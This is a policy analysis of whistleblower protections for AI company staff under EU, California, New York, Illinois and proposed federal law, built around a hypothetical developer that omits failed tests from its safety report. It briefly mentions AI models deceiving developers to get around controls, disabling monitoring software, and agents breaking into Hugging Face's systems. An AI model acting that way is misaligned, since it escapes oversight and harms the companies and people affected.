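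The AI Office also needs people who can assess the reports it receives. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is a small team to check the safety documents of a dozen frontier developers, so a report that identifies one missing batch of 20 runs would save it a lot of searching.

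## Whistleblower law in the United States

The evaluator in San Francisco has no EU protection, so she has to rely on American law. An American employer can normally dismiss someone for any reason or none, unless a statute forbids the reason. Whistleblower statutes forbid retaliation against certain people for making certain kinds of report to certain recipients. Congress has not passed such a statute for AI, but California's SB 53 has protected some AI staff since January 2026.

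### What general law already protects

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any job who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of a law or regulation. They can report to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employer must not punish them for reporting or because it suspects they will. An employee who sues and wins can recover damages and legal costs, and the company may owe a penalty of up to $10,000.

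The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal securities law, protects staff of listed companies and of their contractors who report fraud on shareholders to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, people who have reported to the SEC can sue for double their lost pay if their employer retaliates. A developer that hid a dangerous test result from investors might have committed securities fraud, but only if a reasonable investor would care about the result. Such an investor may not care about a danger to strangers.

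These laws all require the employee to suspect a breach of the law, but releasing a dangerous model may not be illegal. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

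Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, had found in 2024 that its model could attack a power grid, published the result honestly and released the model anyway. An employee who warned the state's attorney general would probably not have been reporting a breach of the law, only a danger, so Larkfield could have dismissed her for it.

Trade secret law also leaves a gap for employees who report dangers without suspecting a violation of law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation. An employee who sends a test log to the authorities only because its contents are frightening does not clearly qualify.

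### The bill that California's governor vetoed

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have closed much of this gap. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Staff could have told the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", even if the developer had broken no rule. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

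The bill counted corporate officers as employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. It would have barred the developer from preventing such a report or punishing anyone for it, and a whistleblower could have asked a court for a temporary order, such as one restoring her job.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether a model was used in high-risk settings. The bill's whistleblower provisions therefore did not become law, although they were not the reason for the veto.

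### Who can use SB 53

SB 53 became law a year later with weaker duties on developers and a narrower group of protected staff. It defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* reproduces two of the four kinds of incident: loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The other two are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death, injury or property damage.

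The definition clearly covers an evaluator who tests for dangerous capabilities, and probably a security engineer who guards the weights. It probably leaves out an engineer who adds the model to an office product, or a communications officer who edits the safety report. People whose jobs fall in between will find it hard to tell whether they are covered. A researcher who works on making models faster might be the first to see a model disable its monitoring software, but nobody made her responsible for that risk. The company also writes the job descriptions, so it has some influence over who is covered.

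A covered employee can report information if she has reasonable cause to believe it shows either that SB 53 has been violated or that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Under the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer's model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

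No court appears to have explained what makes such a danger "specific and substantial". Federal courts have long applied almost the same words to reports by civil servants, asking how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be. Under that test, a report about a model that succeeds in 3 of 20 simulated attacks is much stronger if Larkfield plans to release the model next week than if it is an old prototype that nobody uses.

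According to FindLaw's text of section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, the recipients are the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The last category is oddly narrow. Larkfield's head of internal audit can investigate, but may not be a covered employee, because auditing accounts and procedures is different from managing the risk of a catastrophe. The chair of the board's risk committee is not an employee, although a court might accept that a director has authority over everyone at the company. An employee who wants to tell either of them would be safer also using the company's formal channel or copying in her manager.

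The developer must not retaliate against an employee for making these reports or have any rule or contract that prevents them. In court, the employee must first show that her report contributed to the dismissal or other penalty. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. She can ask for a temporary order while the case continues, and the court may award her attorney's fees if she wins. SB 53 does not list damages such as back pay, so she would probably add a claim under section 1102.5 or under California's general rule against dismissals that violate public policy.

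### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. The employer does not have to be an AI developer, and the bill has no threshold for computing power or revenue.

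The bill covers two subjects. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a model at or near the state of the art. An "AI violation" is any breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second part of this definition would protect someone whose employer has broken no law. It also lacks SB 53's minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion, so an employee could report a model that gives a few users dangerous medical advice.

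Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the bill as requiring only good faith. The bill's text is slightly stricter. The whistleblower must "reasonably" believe that the conduct qualifies, so a sincere belief that no sensible colleague could share would not be enough.

Under the bill, she could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, a member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or someone else at the company whom she reasonably believes can deal with the problem. That last category would include Larkfield's head of internal audit, whom SB 53 may leave out. The bill does not limit regulators to federal ones, so it should cover a state attorney general, but it is unclear whether it also covers the EU's AI Office. It does not cover reports to journalists.

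Under the bill, a whistleblower must first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights a six-year limit for claims, but that limit applies to the lawsuit. The complaint follows the procedure in an aviation safety law, which allows only 90 days to file. If Larkfield dismissed the evaluator on 1 March, she would probably have to complain by 30 May. If she filed that day and received no final decision, she could go to court after 26 November. An employee who relied on the six-year limit and waited a year to complain could lose her case.

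The aviation law's burden of proof is similar to SB 53's. It could decide a case like one that Sayidali and colleagues cite, in which an OpenAI safety executive lost her job in January 2026, weeks after objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with her departure. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but under the bill, if she showed that her objections had contributed to the decision, OpenAI would have to produce strong evidence for its reason.

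A whistleblower who won would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Suppose the evaluator earned $300,000 a year, found another job at $200,000, and won after 18 months. Assuming the usual deduction for what she earned elsewhere, she would be owed $150,000 in back pay, which the bill would double to $300,000. Her lost equity could be worth far more, and she could claim it as compensation, but the bill has no rule for how a court should value shares she had not yet earned.

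No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the whistleblower into private arbitration first. California could not easily do the same, because a federal statute generally protects arbitration agreements from state bans. However, the bill does not forbid employers from putting void clauses in contracts, and these could still deter a departing employee. AIWI therefore wants a ban on discouraging reports, modelled on the SEC rule that was the basis for the complaint about OpenAI's agreements. It also wants temporary court orders and limited protection for public disclosures.

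The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has wide support but has moved slowly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups sent a letter of support to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee on health, education, labour and pensions has jurisdiction. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote. Any single lawmaker can block such a request, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains. The attempt failed, and according to Legal 500 the bill was still pending on 5 November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

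### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents. It contains no whistleblower protection, so staff in New York rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers current and former employees and many individual contractors in every industry. Section 740 protects them when they report a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer in New York is therefore protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law, while an engineer in the same job in California generally is not.

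Illinois has its own law on frontier developers, SB 315, but the state's general Whistleblower Act already protects employees who report a danger. Since January 2025 it has covered employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to an authority, a supervisor or a board member. A report to the chair of a risk committee is therefore more clearly protected in Illinois than under SB 53.

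The RAISE Act and SB 315 still help whistleblowers indirectly. If a law requires a developer to report an incident, hiding it is a breach, which an employee can report without proving how dangerous the model is.

Connecticut is among the states that have recently passed AI laws, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). An older Connecticut statute, section 31-51q, is unusual because it prohibits even private employers from punishing speech that the First Amendment would protect against the government, which can include speaking to a newspaper about a matter of public concern. An employee loses this protection if the speech substantially interferes with her work or working relationships, and a court would probably be unsympathetic if she had leaked confidential test logs.

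The table compares the main laws and bills.

| Measure | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | What the employer must not do | What the employee can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | A breach of a law or regulation | Government agencies, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | Retaliate, or have a rule against reporting | Damages, a penalty of up to $10,000, legal costs |
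| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Employees and officers; contractors and advisers who work on severe risks | A breach of the bill, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Attorney general or Labor Commissioner | Prevent a report or retaliate | A temporary court order |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate | Retaliate, or have a rule or contract against reporting | A temporary court order, legal costs |
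| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | Weak security, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague who can act | Retaliate; waivers have no effect | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees; many individual contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger | A supervisor or a public body | Retaliate | Reinstatement, back pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
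| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger | Authorities, a supervisor or a board member | Retaliate, or have a rule against reporting to authorities | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |

### The missing batch under American law

Suppose Larkfield is large enough that all of SB 53's duties apply. Before releasing its model, it publishes the safety report the law requires. The report describes the 20 power-grid runs that failed but omits the earlier batch, in which 3 of 20 succeeded. Nobody has been hurt when the evaluator in San Francisco notices the omission.

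The evaluator's easiest argument is that Larkfield broke SB 53. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. Larkfield's framework requires extra safeguards if any run succeeds, so releasing the model without them looks like a breach. The company could reply that the first prompt gave too many hints and that it omitted the batch in good faith. The law excuses a statement made in good faith if it was reasonable in the circumstances. But the evaluator needs only reasonable cause to believe that Larkfield broke the law, so she does not have to win that argument.

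Both SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect her if she tells her manager or California's attorney general, but neither protects her if she tells a reporter. She could try to argue that firing her for warning the public violates public policy, but no statute would clearly support her, and Larkfield could also sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

If she is instead a product engineer who found the first batch in a shared folder, SB 53's whistleblower section does not cover her, because managing these risks is not her job. Section 1102.5 still does, because it protects any employee who reports a breach of state law, including SB 53. She can tell her manager or the attorney general, just as the evaluator can. Because SB 53 made misleading safety reports illegal, she has a protection she would not have had in 2024.

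The engineer's position is worse if Larkfield has broken no law. Suppose its framework allows the release and the report gives both batches in full, but she thinks it is reckless to sell a model that succeeds in 15% of simulated attacks on a power grid. Under California law she has no violation to report, and Larkfield can dismiss her for telling the attorney general. The evaluator could still use SB 53 if a court accepted that the danger was specific and substantial. The federal bill would protect both of them on much the same condition.

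In California, contractors have the least protection because SB 53 and section 1102.5 cover only employees. Some people with contractor agreements are legally employees, however. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company shows, among other things, that it does not control how she works and that the work is outside its usual business. A freelance tester who works on Larkfield's models at a desk in its office would have a good case that she is an employee, but she would have to win that case before a court considered whether Larkfield had retaliated.

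If a tester works for an outside evaluation company, her employer cannot punish her for reporting a breach, but Larkfield can end its contract with the company. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the law for giving evaluation providers no protection. The federal bill would not fully solve this problem, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the individual whistleblower for work, and Larkfield pays the tester's company rather than the tester.

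The next table shows whom each person could tell about the missing batch and be protected from retaliation. None of the laws in the table protects any of them for going to a journalist.

| Measure | Evaluator | Product engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Manager or attorney general | Manager or attorney general | Nobody, unless she is legally an employee |
| SB 53 | Manager or attorney general | Nobody, in most cases | Nobody, unless she is legally an employee |
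| SB 1047, had it become law | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, if she worked on severe risks |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if it passes | Manager or attorney general | Manager or attorney general | Manager or attorney general, if Larkfield pays her directly |
| New York Labor Law 740, if she works there | Manager, then attorney general | Manager, then attorney general | Manager, then attorney general, if she works for herself |

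The evaluator's protection may also depend on which authority she tells. SB 53 protects a report to "the Attorney General", meaning California's, or to a federal authority, and the EU's AI Office is neither. Section 1102.5 refers more broadly to a government agency, but a court might decide that this means an American one. If she wants the AI Office to know about the missing batch, she would be safer also telling California's attorney general and keeping proof of that report. Larkfield could still claim that it dismissed her only for writing to the AI Office.

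### Does SB 53 protect too few people?

Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* calls SB 53's definition of a covered employee unprecedented. It argues that the law also lacks proper remedies, a time limit for claims and a full definition of a protected disclosure. LawAI thinks SB 53 partly achieves what an ideal law would do, but objects that it leaves the reporting of catastrophic dangers to an unclearly defined group of employees. The company itself has no duty to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger, although it must report an incident that has already happened.

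SB 53's supporters can reasonably defend its narrow coverage. The staff who assess severe risks usually have the best evidence of them, and the law gives them the right to report a danger even when nobody has broken a rule. Everyone else can still report a breach under section 1102.5. Keeping the group small also makes it less likely that someone who has misread a test log will send trade secrets to several authorities.

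This answer works for the missing batch, where the product engineer keeps her protection. It fails when the danger is real but the company is following the law, because the first person to notice may have a job the law doesn't cover. Thousands of staff at a frontier developer may use an unreleased model every day, and an internal team saw worrying behaviour from the agents that broke into Hugging Face weeks before the break-in. An engineer who sees such behaviour has to guess whether it breaks a law before she knows whether she can safely report it. California could reduce the problem by protecting any employee who learns of a catastrophic risk through her work, without opening the law to everyone.

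SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised information each year, starting in 2027, about the reports that covered employees make. Very low numbers could result from the narrow definition of "covered employee", from fear, or from a lack of serious problems.

### New York's appeal to AI insiders

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked people who knew of dangerous or possibly unlawful conduct at AI companies to report it to her office (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* says that whistleblowers can use a secure portal and file confidentially. James named several laws she might enforce, including a state data security law, the federal computer hacking law and the RAISE Act. The hacking law seems an obvious choice because AI agents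 broke into other companies' systems that summer.

Two months later she set up an AI enforcement unit, which Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) dates to 17 November. The unit will enforce the RAISE Act and give technical help to the rest of her office. This makes the appeal more credible, since a whistleblower takes a risk for little benefit if nobody who receives the report can understand a test log.

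The appeal did not change the law on retaliation, and it could mislead some of the people it is meant to encourage. Section 740 protects a report to an authority only if the employee first makes a good-faith effort to tell her employer and gives it a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if she reasonably expects someone to destroy evidence, or if she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and will not act. An engineer who goes straight to the portal over an ordinary concern might not be protected. The EU's Whistleblower Directive lets employees go to an authority first.

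California's SB 53 does not list New York's attorney general as a recipient, so the evaluator in San Francisco would have to rely on section 1102.5, which refers more broadly to government agencies. She can avoid doubt about her protection by also reporting to California's attorney general.

### What federal pre-emption would change

Congress could override (pre-empt) much of this state law. President Trump has already tried to restrain the states without Congress. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding some funds from states that have them. Governors and members of both parties objected. SB 53 still took effect in January 2026, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

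The main proposal in Congress began as a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could keep their rules on how people use AI and their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. According to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

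A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace them with federal duties. Companies training frontier models would have to publish information about the models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

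The effect on whistleblowers would depend on details that have had little attention. SB 53's whistleblower section applies only to frontier developers, so a company could argue that Congress overrode it along with the state's other AI rules. Section 1102.5 applies to every employer and should survive, but it protects only reports of illegal conduct. If Congress removed SB 53's ban on misleading safety statements without replacing it, the product engineer might no longer have a breach to report. If the FRONTIER Act made the same omission illegal, she would keep her protection, because section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law. The evaluator could still lose her right to report a danger that breaks no law, unless Congress also passed Grassley's bill or a similar one.

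By the autumn the federal effort had slowed. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the November elections. In the House, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the parts of his package could reach a floor vote as one bill in December. That would leave only a few weeks before the current Congress ends and its unfinished bills lapse. On 27 November, Crowell & Moring was still advising companies to prepare for the RAISE Act to take effect on 1 January. It also noted that the election winners had promised federal action on AI, so the next Congress may well take up pre-emption again.

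## Disputed choices in whistleblower protection

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues raised most of the current disputes in their June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI staff and two came from Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

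The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their models' dangers and have only weak duties to tell governments about them. Staff could fill the gap, but their confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the company itself. The letter therefore asked companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by taking away vested equity.
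2. They would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as trade secrets stayed safe.
4. They would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risk after other routes had failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline, and it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google declined to comment to *The New York Times*. Companies have since made the most progress on the first principle, after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, but no frontier developer appears to have accepted the fourth.

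In the fourth principle, the signatories conceded that staff should begin with a confidential process once an adequate one exists. But they did not specify who decides whether it is adequate, and a company will naturally consider its own hotline adequate.

### Do insiders find what others miss?

The signatories called employees "among the few people" who can hold AI companies accountable. The best evidence on this comes from fraud cases. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) claim that whistleblower protections uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits uncover 16.5%. They cite a 2018 law review article, but the figures closely match a 2016 survey of fraud examiners, in which tips uncovered 39.1% of cases. Employees provided 51.5% of those tips, so employee tips uncovered about 20% of the cases. Most of the cases also involved theft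 from the employer, which employers usually want to know about.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17%, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. The sample came from shareholder lawsuits, so it leaves out any fraud that nobody discovered.

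These findings apply best when an employee of an AI developer reports something that has already happened. If an employee reports that the hypothetical developer Larkfield left 20 test runs out of a report, an investigator can check the records, much as they would if a company were accused of leaving a debt out of its accounts. The findings apply poorly to a warning that a model might one day help someone make a pathogen. Such a warning is a forecast, and if nothing happens, nobody may ever learn whether the warning was wrong or the company's safeguards worked. Fraud researchers can count exposed frauds, but nobody has a comparable list of AI disasters that whistleblowers prevented.

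AI staff may also differ from accountants. Outsiders understand frontier models less well than they understand company accounts, so insiders' reports matter more. But many AI staff own shares in their employer and could lose a lot of money by reporting it.

### Reports of danger or only of law-breaking

California's general whistleblower statute does not protect people who report dangers that involve no violation of law. In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) treats this as the most important gap for legislators to close.

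SB 53 has since closed part of this gap for staff who manage severe risks, but only for certain kinds of catastrophe. The institute, writing about an earlier draft, gave the example of a model that could show a terrorist how to make conventional explosives. The final law still limits its weapons provision to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a tester who found this danger would probably lack protection even if hundreds of people could die. Ganz and Koch want the law to cover dangers to the public whatever their cause.

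Charlie Bullock, of the same institute, has argued for the pending federal bill, which would protect reports of danger. *A Right to Warn*, a Lawfare podcast episode with Bullock, presents the bill as a light-touch way to give the government more information about AI risks. The bill would not regulate how companies build models. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

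A company could object that a lawyer can tell it whether a release is illegal, but nobody can reliably tell it whether the release is dangerous. AI researchers disagree about the dangers of their products more than most professionals do. If a sincere belief in danger were enough for protection, an employee who thought the whole industry reckless could report her employer every month, and the company might fear dismissing her even for poor work.

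That would be a serious problem if employees only had to be sincere, but the main proposals are stricter. Ganz and Koch would protect a belief only if a reasonable person with similar expertise could share it, and the federal bill requires the danger to be substantial and specific. The employee would also have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. New York and Illinois already apply a danger standard to employers in every industry, so an AI company that opposes one is asking for lighter treatment than other employers there get. The uncertainty is worth accepting, because otherwise employees could not safely report a danger until legislators had banned it.

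It is hard to establish how far companies have fought whistleblower provisions. Khalid (2026) says in *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* that a number of AI companies lobbied against SB 53, but does not name them. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill, but one of their main published complaints was that it singled out large developers. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The Institute for Law & AI found that some prominent opponents of the earlier SB 1047 approved of SB 53 while it was still a draft. The institute considers whistleblower protection less controversial in the industry than most AI regulation.

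### Going to the press

Ganz and Koch want stronger protection on almost every point, but they advise American legislators against protecting disclosures to the public because they say this would be unprecedented in the United States. That claim is too strong, since federal civil servants can already have protection when they speak to a reporter. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a journalist about a plan to remove marshals from some overnight flights. It did so because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure. Employees of private companies rarely have similar protection.

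The main argument for going to the press is speed. Wiblin argues that there often won't be time to wait for governments to act, and that companies respond to public anger because they fear losing staff. Press coverage led OpenAI to drop its exit terms within a week, while the complaint to the SEC has led to no announced action.

However, any reader could see what was wrong with those contracts. A journalist is less able to judge whether 3 successes in 20 simulated attacks mean a model is dangerous, and publishing the details could help someone repeat the attacks. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting such disclosures too broadly could help criminals or foreign powers copy a dangerous capability.

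The letter's signatories and the EU's legislators chose a similar compromise, in which staff normally go public only after a confidential report has failed. The weakness is the delay. Larkfield could release its model well before the EU's three-month deadline for an authority to answer, and it is not yet clear how courts will apply the exception for imminent danger. The American bill offers a useful middle route by letting staff report to a member of Congress, who can raise a problem publicly without revealing the test prompts.

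### Jacob Coxon and the difference between dissent and hidden facts

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, before any of his equity vested, and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) says that 100 million people saw his posts. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* says that he spent three years at the two companies together, only four months of that at Anthropic, whereas Fortune's headline gives him three years at Anthropic alone.

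Coxon was giving his opinion of where the industry was heading, and his posts identified no particular test log that an investigator could request. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. He also told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

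By contrast, the Larkfield evaluator who noticed the missing batch of tests may have no opinion about the future of AI, but she knows that her employer left out a result. An investigator with the logs could confirm the omission in an afternoon.

Coxon came closest to revealing a hidden fact when he wrote that executives and senior researchers expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press. Such a gap could matter to investors. But some of these fears were already public. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's chief executive puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied to Coxon on X that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%.

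Whistleblower laws protect a report like the evaluator's if she sends it to the right recipient, but they generally do not protect public dissent like Coxon's. SB 53 and California's general statute do not cover posts on X, and the federal bill would not either. The EU's Directive requires a breach of law. Even if Coxon had sent the same words to California's attorney general, SB 53 would probably not have covered him, because he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and because a prediction about future systems is not a specific danger.

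Anthropic could not dismiss him because he had resigned, but Hubinger still worked there when he replied. Other laws might protect a current employee like Hubinger. California forbids employers from controlling their staff's political activities, and its courts have read this ban broadly enough that it might protect a public call for AI legislation. An employee who only predicted disaster would have a weaker case.

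Dissent can achieve a lot without revealing secrets. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* describes a broader reaction in Congress than earlier warnings from AI staff produced. This is a good argument for the letter's first and third principles. But a law requiring companies to keep every employee who publicly called them reckless would be hard to draft, since some of those employees might be executives or press officers. Companies can more easily promise in their own contracts not to punish criticism that reveals no secrets.

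### Trade secrets, model weights and national security

An AI company's secrets can be worth billions of dollars and fit on a few hard drives. The Institute for Law & AI argues that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's employee and obtain the rival's weights or training methods under the guise of whistleblowing, which would give developers less reason to invest in research. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that legislators have to weigh these concerns against whistleblower protection, but argues that California's law protects too little.

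Most advocates answer that a confidential report to the government exposes far less than publication does. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (Wilson, Gibson et al., 2025) argues that a well-designed law can avoid violating trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on California's policy report, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), recommend a designated government office to receive these reports. Companies would know that trained staff were handling their secrets, and whistleblowers would have more reason to think someone would use the information.

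The institute also suggests that industry would worry less if this office were the only protected route. That would be bad for staff, who would have no other protected route if the office ignored them. But a long list of recipients also has risks. Under the federal bill, an employee could send a confidential test log to any of the 535 members of Congress, and some of their offices keep secrets better than others.

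It would be better to limit what the employee may hand over. The evaluator can prove with a few pages of logs that a batch is missing, and nobody needs the model's weights to check her claim. A law could therefore protect the disclosure of descriptions, internal messages and test records, but not weights. If investigators needed to run the model, they could require the company to give them access. Concerns about classified work need a separate reporting route. American intelligence staff already have one through inspectors general, who can pass urgent concerns to committees of Congress.

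The letter's proposal for an independent expert organisation is harder to reconcile with secrecy. For example, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. OpenAI suspected them of giving details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, partly in disappearing messages, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI's inquiry reportedly began after an article about Astra described a design that makes the model's reasoning less visible to people.

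The three deny breaking any rules. Korbak says OpenAI objected, without giving details, to how he communicated with METR, the organisation investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his answer that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the researchers' letter, cited in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says it found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement.

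California's whistleblower laws would probably not have protected what the researchers told METR or Greenblatt, since neither is an authority or a colleague. Ganz and Koch want laws to protect "duty speech", the concerns that staff raise as a normal part of their job. That would help a tester whose employer claims she was only doing her work, but it would not make METR a lawful recipient. A developer and its evaluator could do more by agreeing in writing what staff may share and how. An honest researcher would then know the limits, and the company could more easily prove a real leak.

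### Should whistleblowers receive a reward?

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. In the year to September 2023 it received over 18,000 tips and awarded nearly $600 million to 68 people, one of whom was due $279 million. Most tips never lead to a case or take years to do so, so an employee cannot count on an award.

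Those totals show that the programme is large, but not that rewards produce more good reports. Dyck, Morse and Zingales have better evidence. The federal False Claims Act rewards people who expose fraud against the American government, which pays for much of the country's healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries, and the researchers found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits. The gap of 27 percentage points is hard to dismiss, though the rewards may not explain all of it because healthcare differs from other industries in many ways.

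Business groups have worried that rewards would draw staff away from internal channels. When the SEC wrote its rules, the US Chamber of Commerce wanted whistleblowers to report inside the company first. The SEC refused to require this in 2011, but it encouraged internal reporting by letting people who go to the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally keep the date of their internal report. Britain's financial regulators rejected rewards in 2014, having found no evidence that they increased the number or quality of reports. They also noted that American rewards went to very few people.

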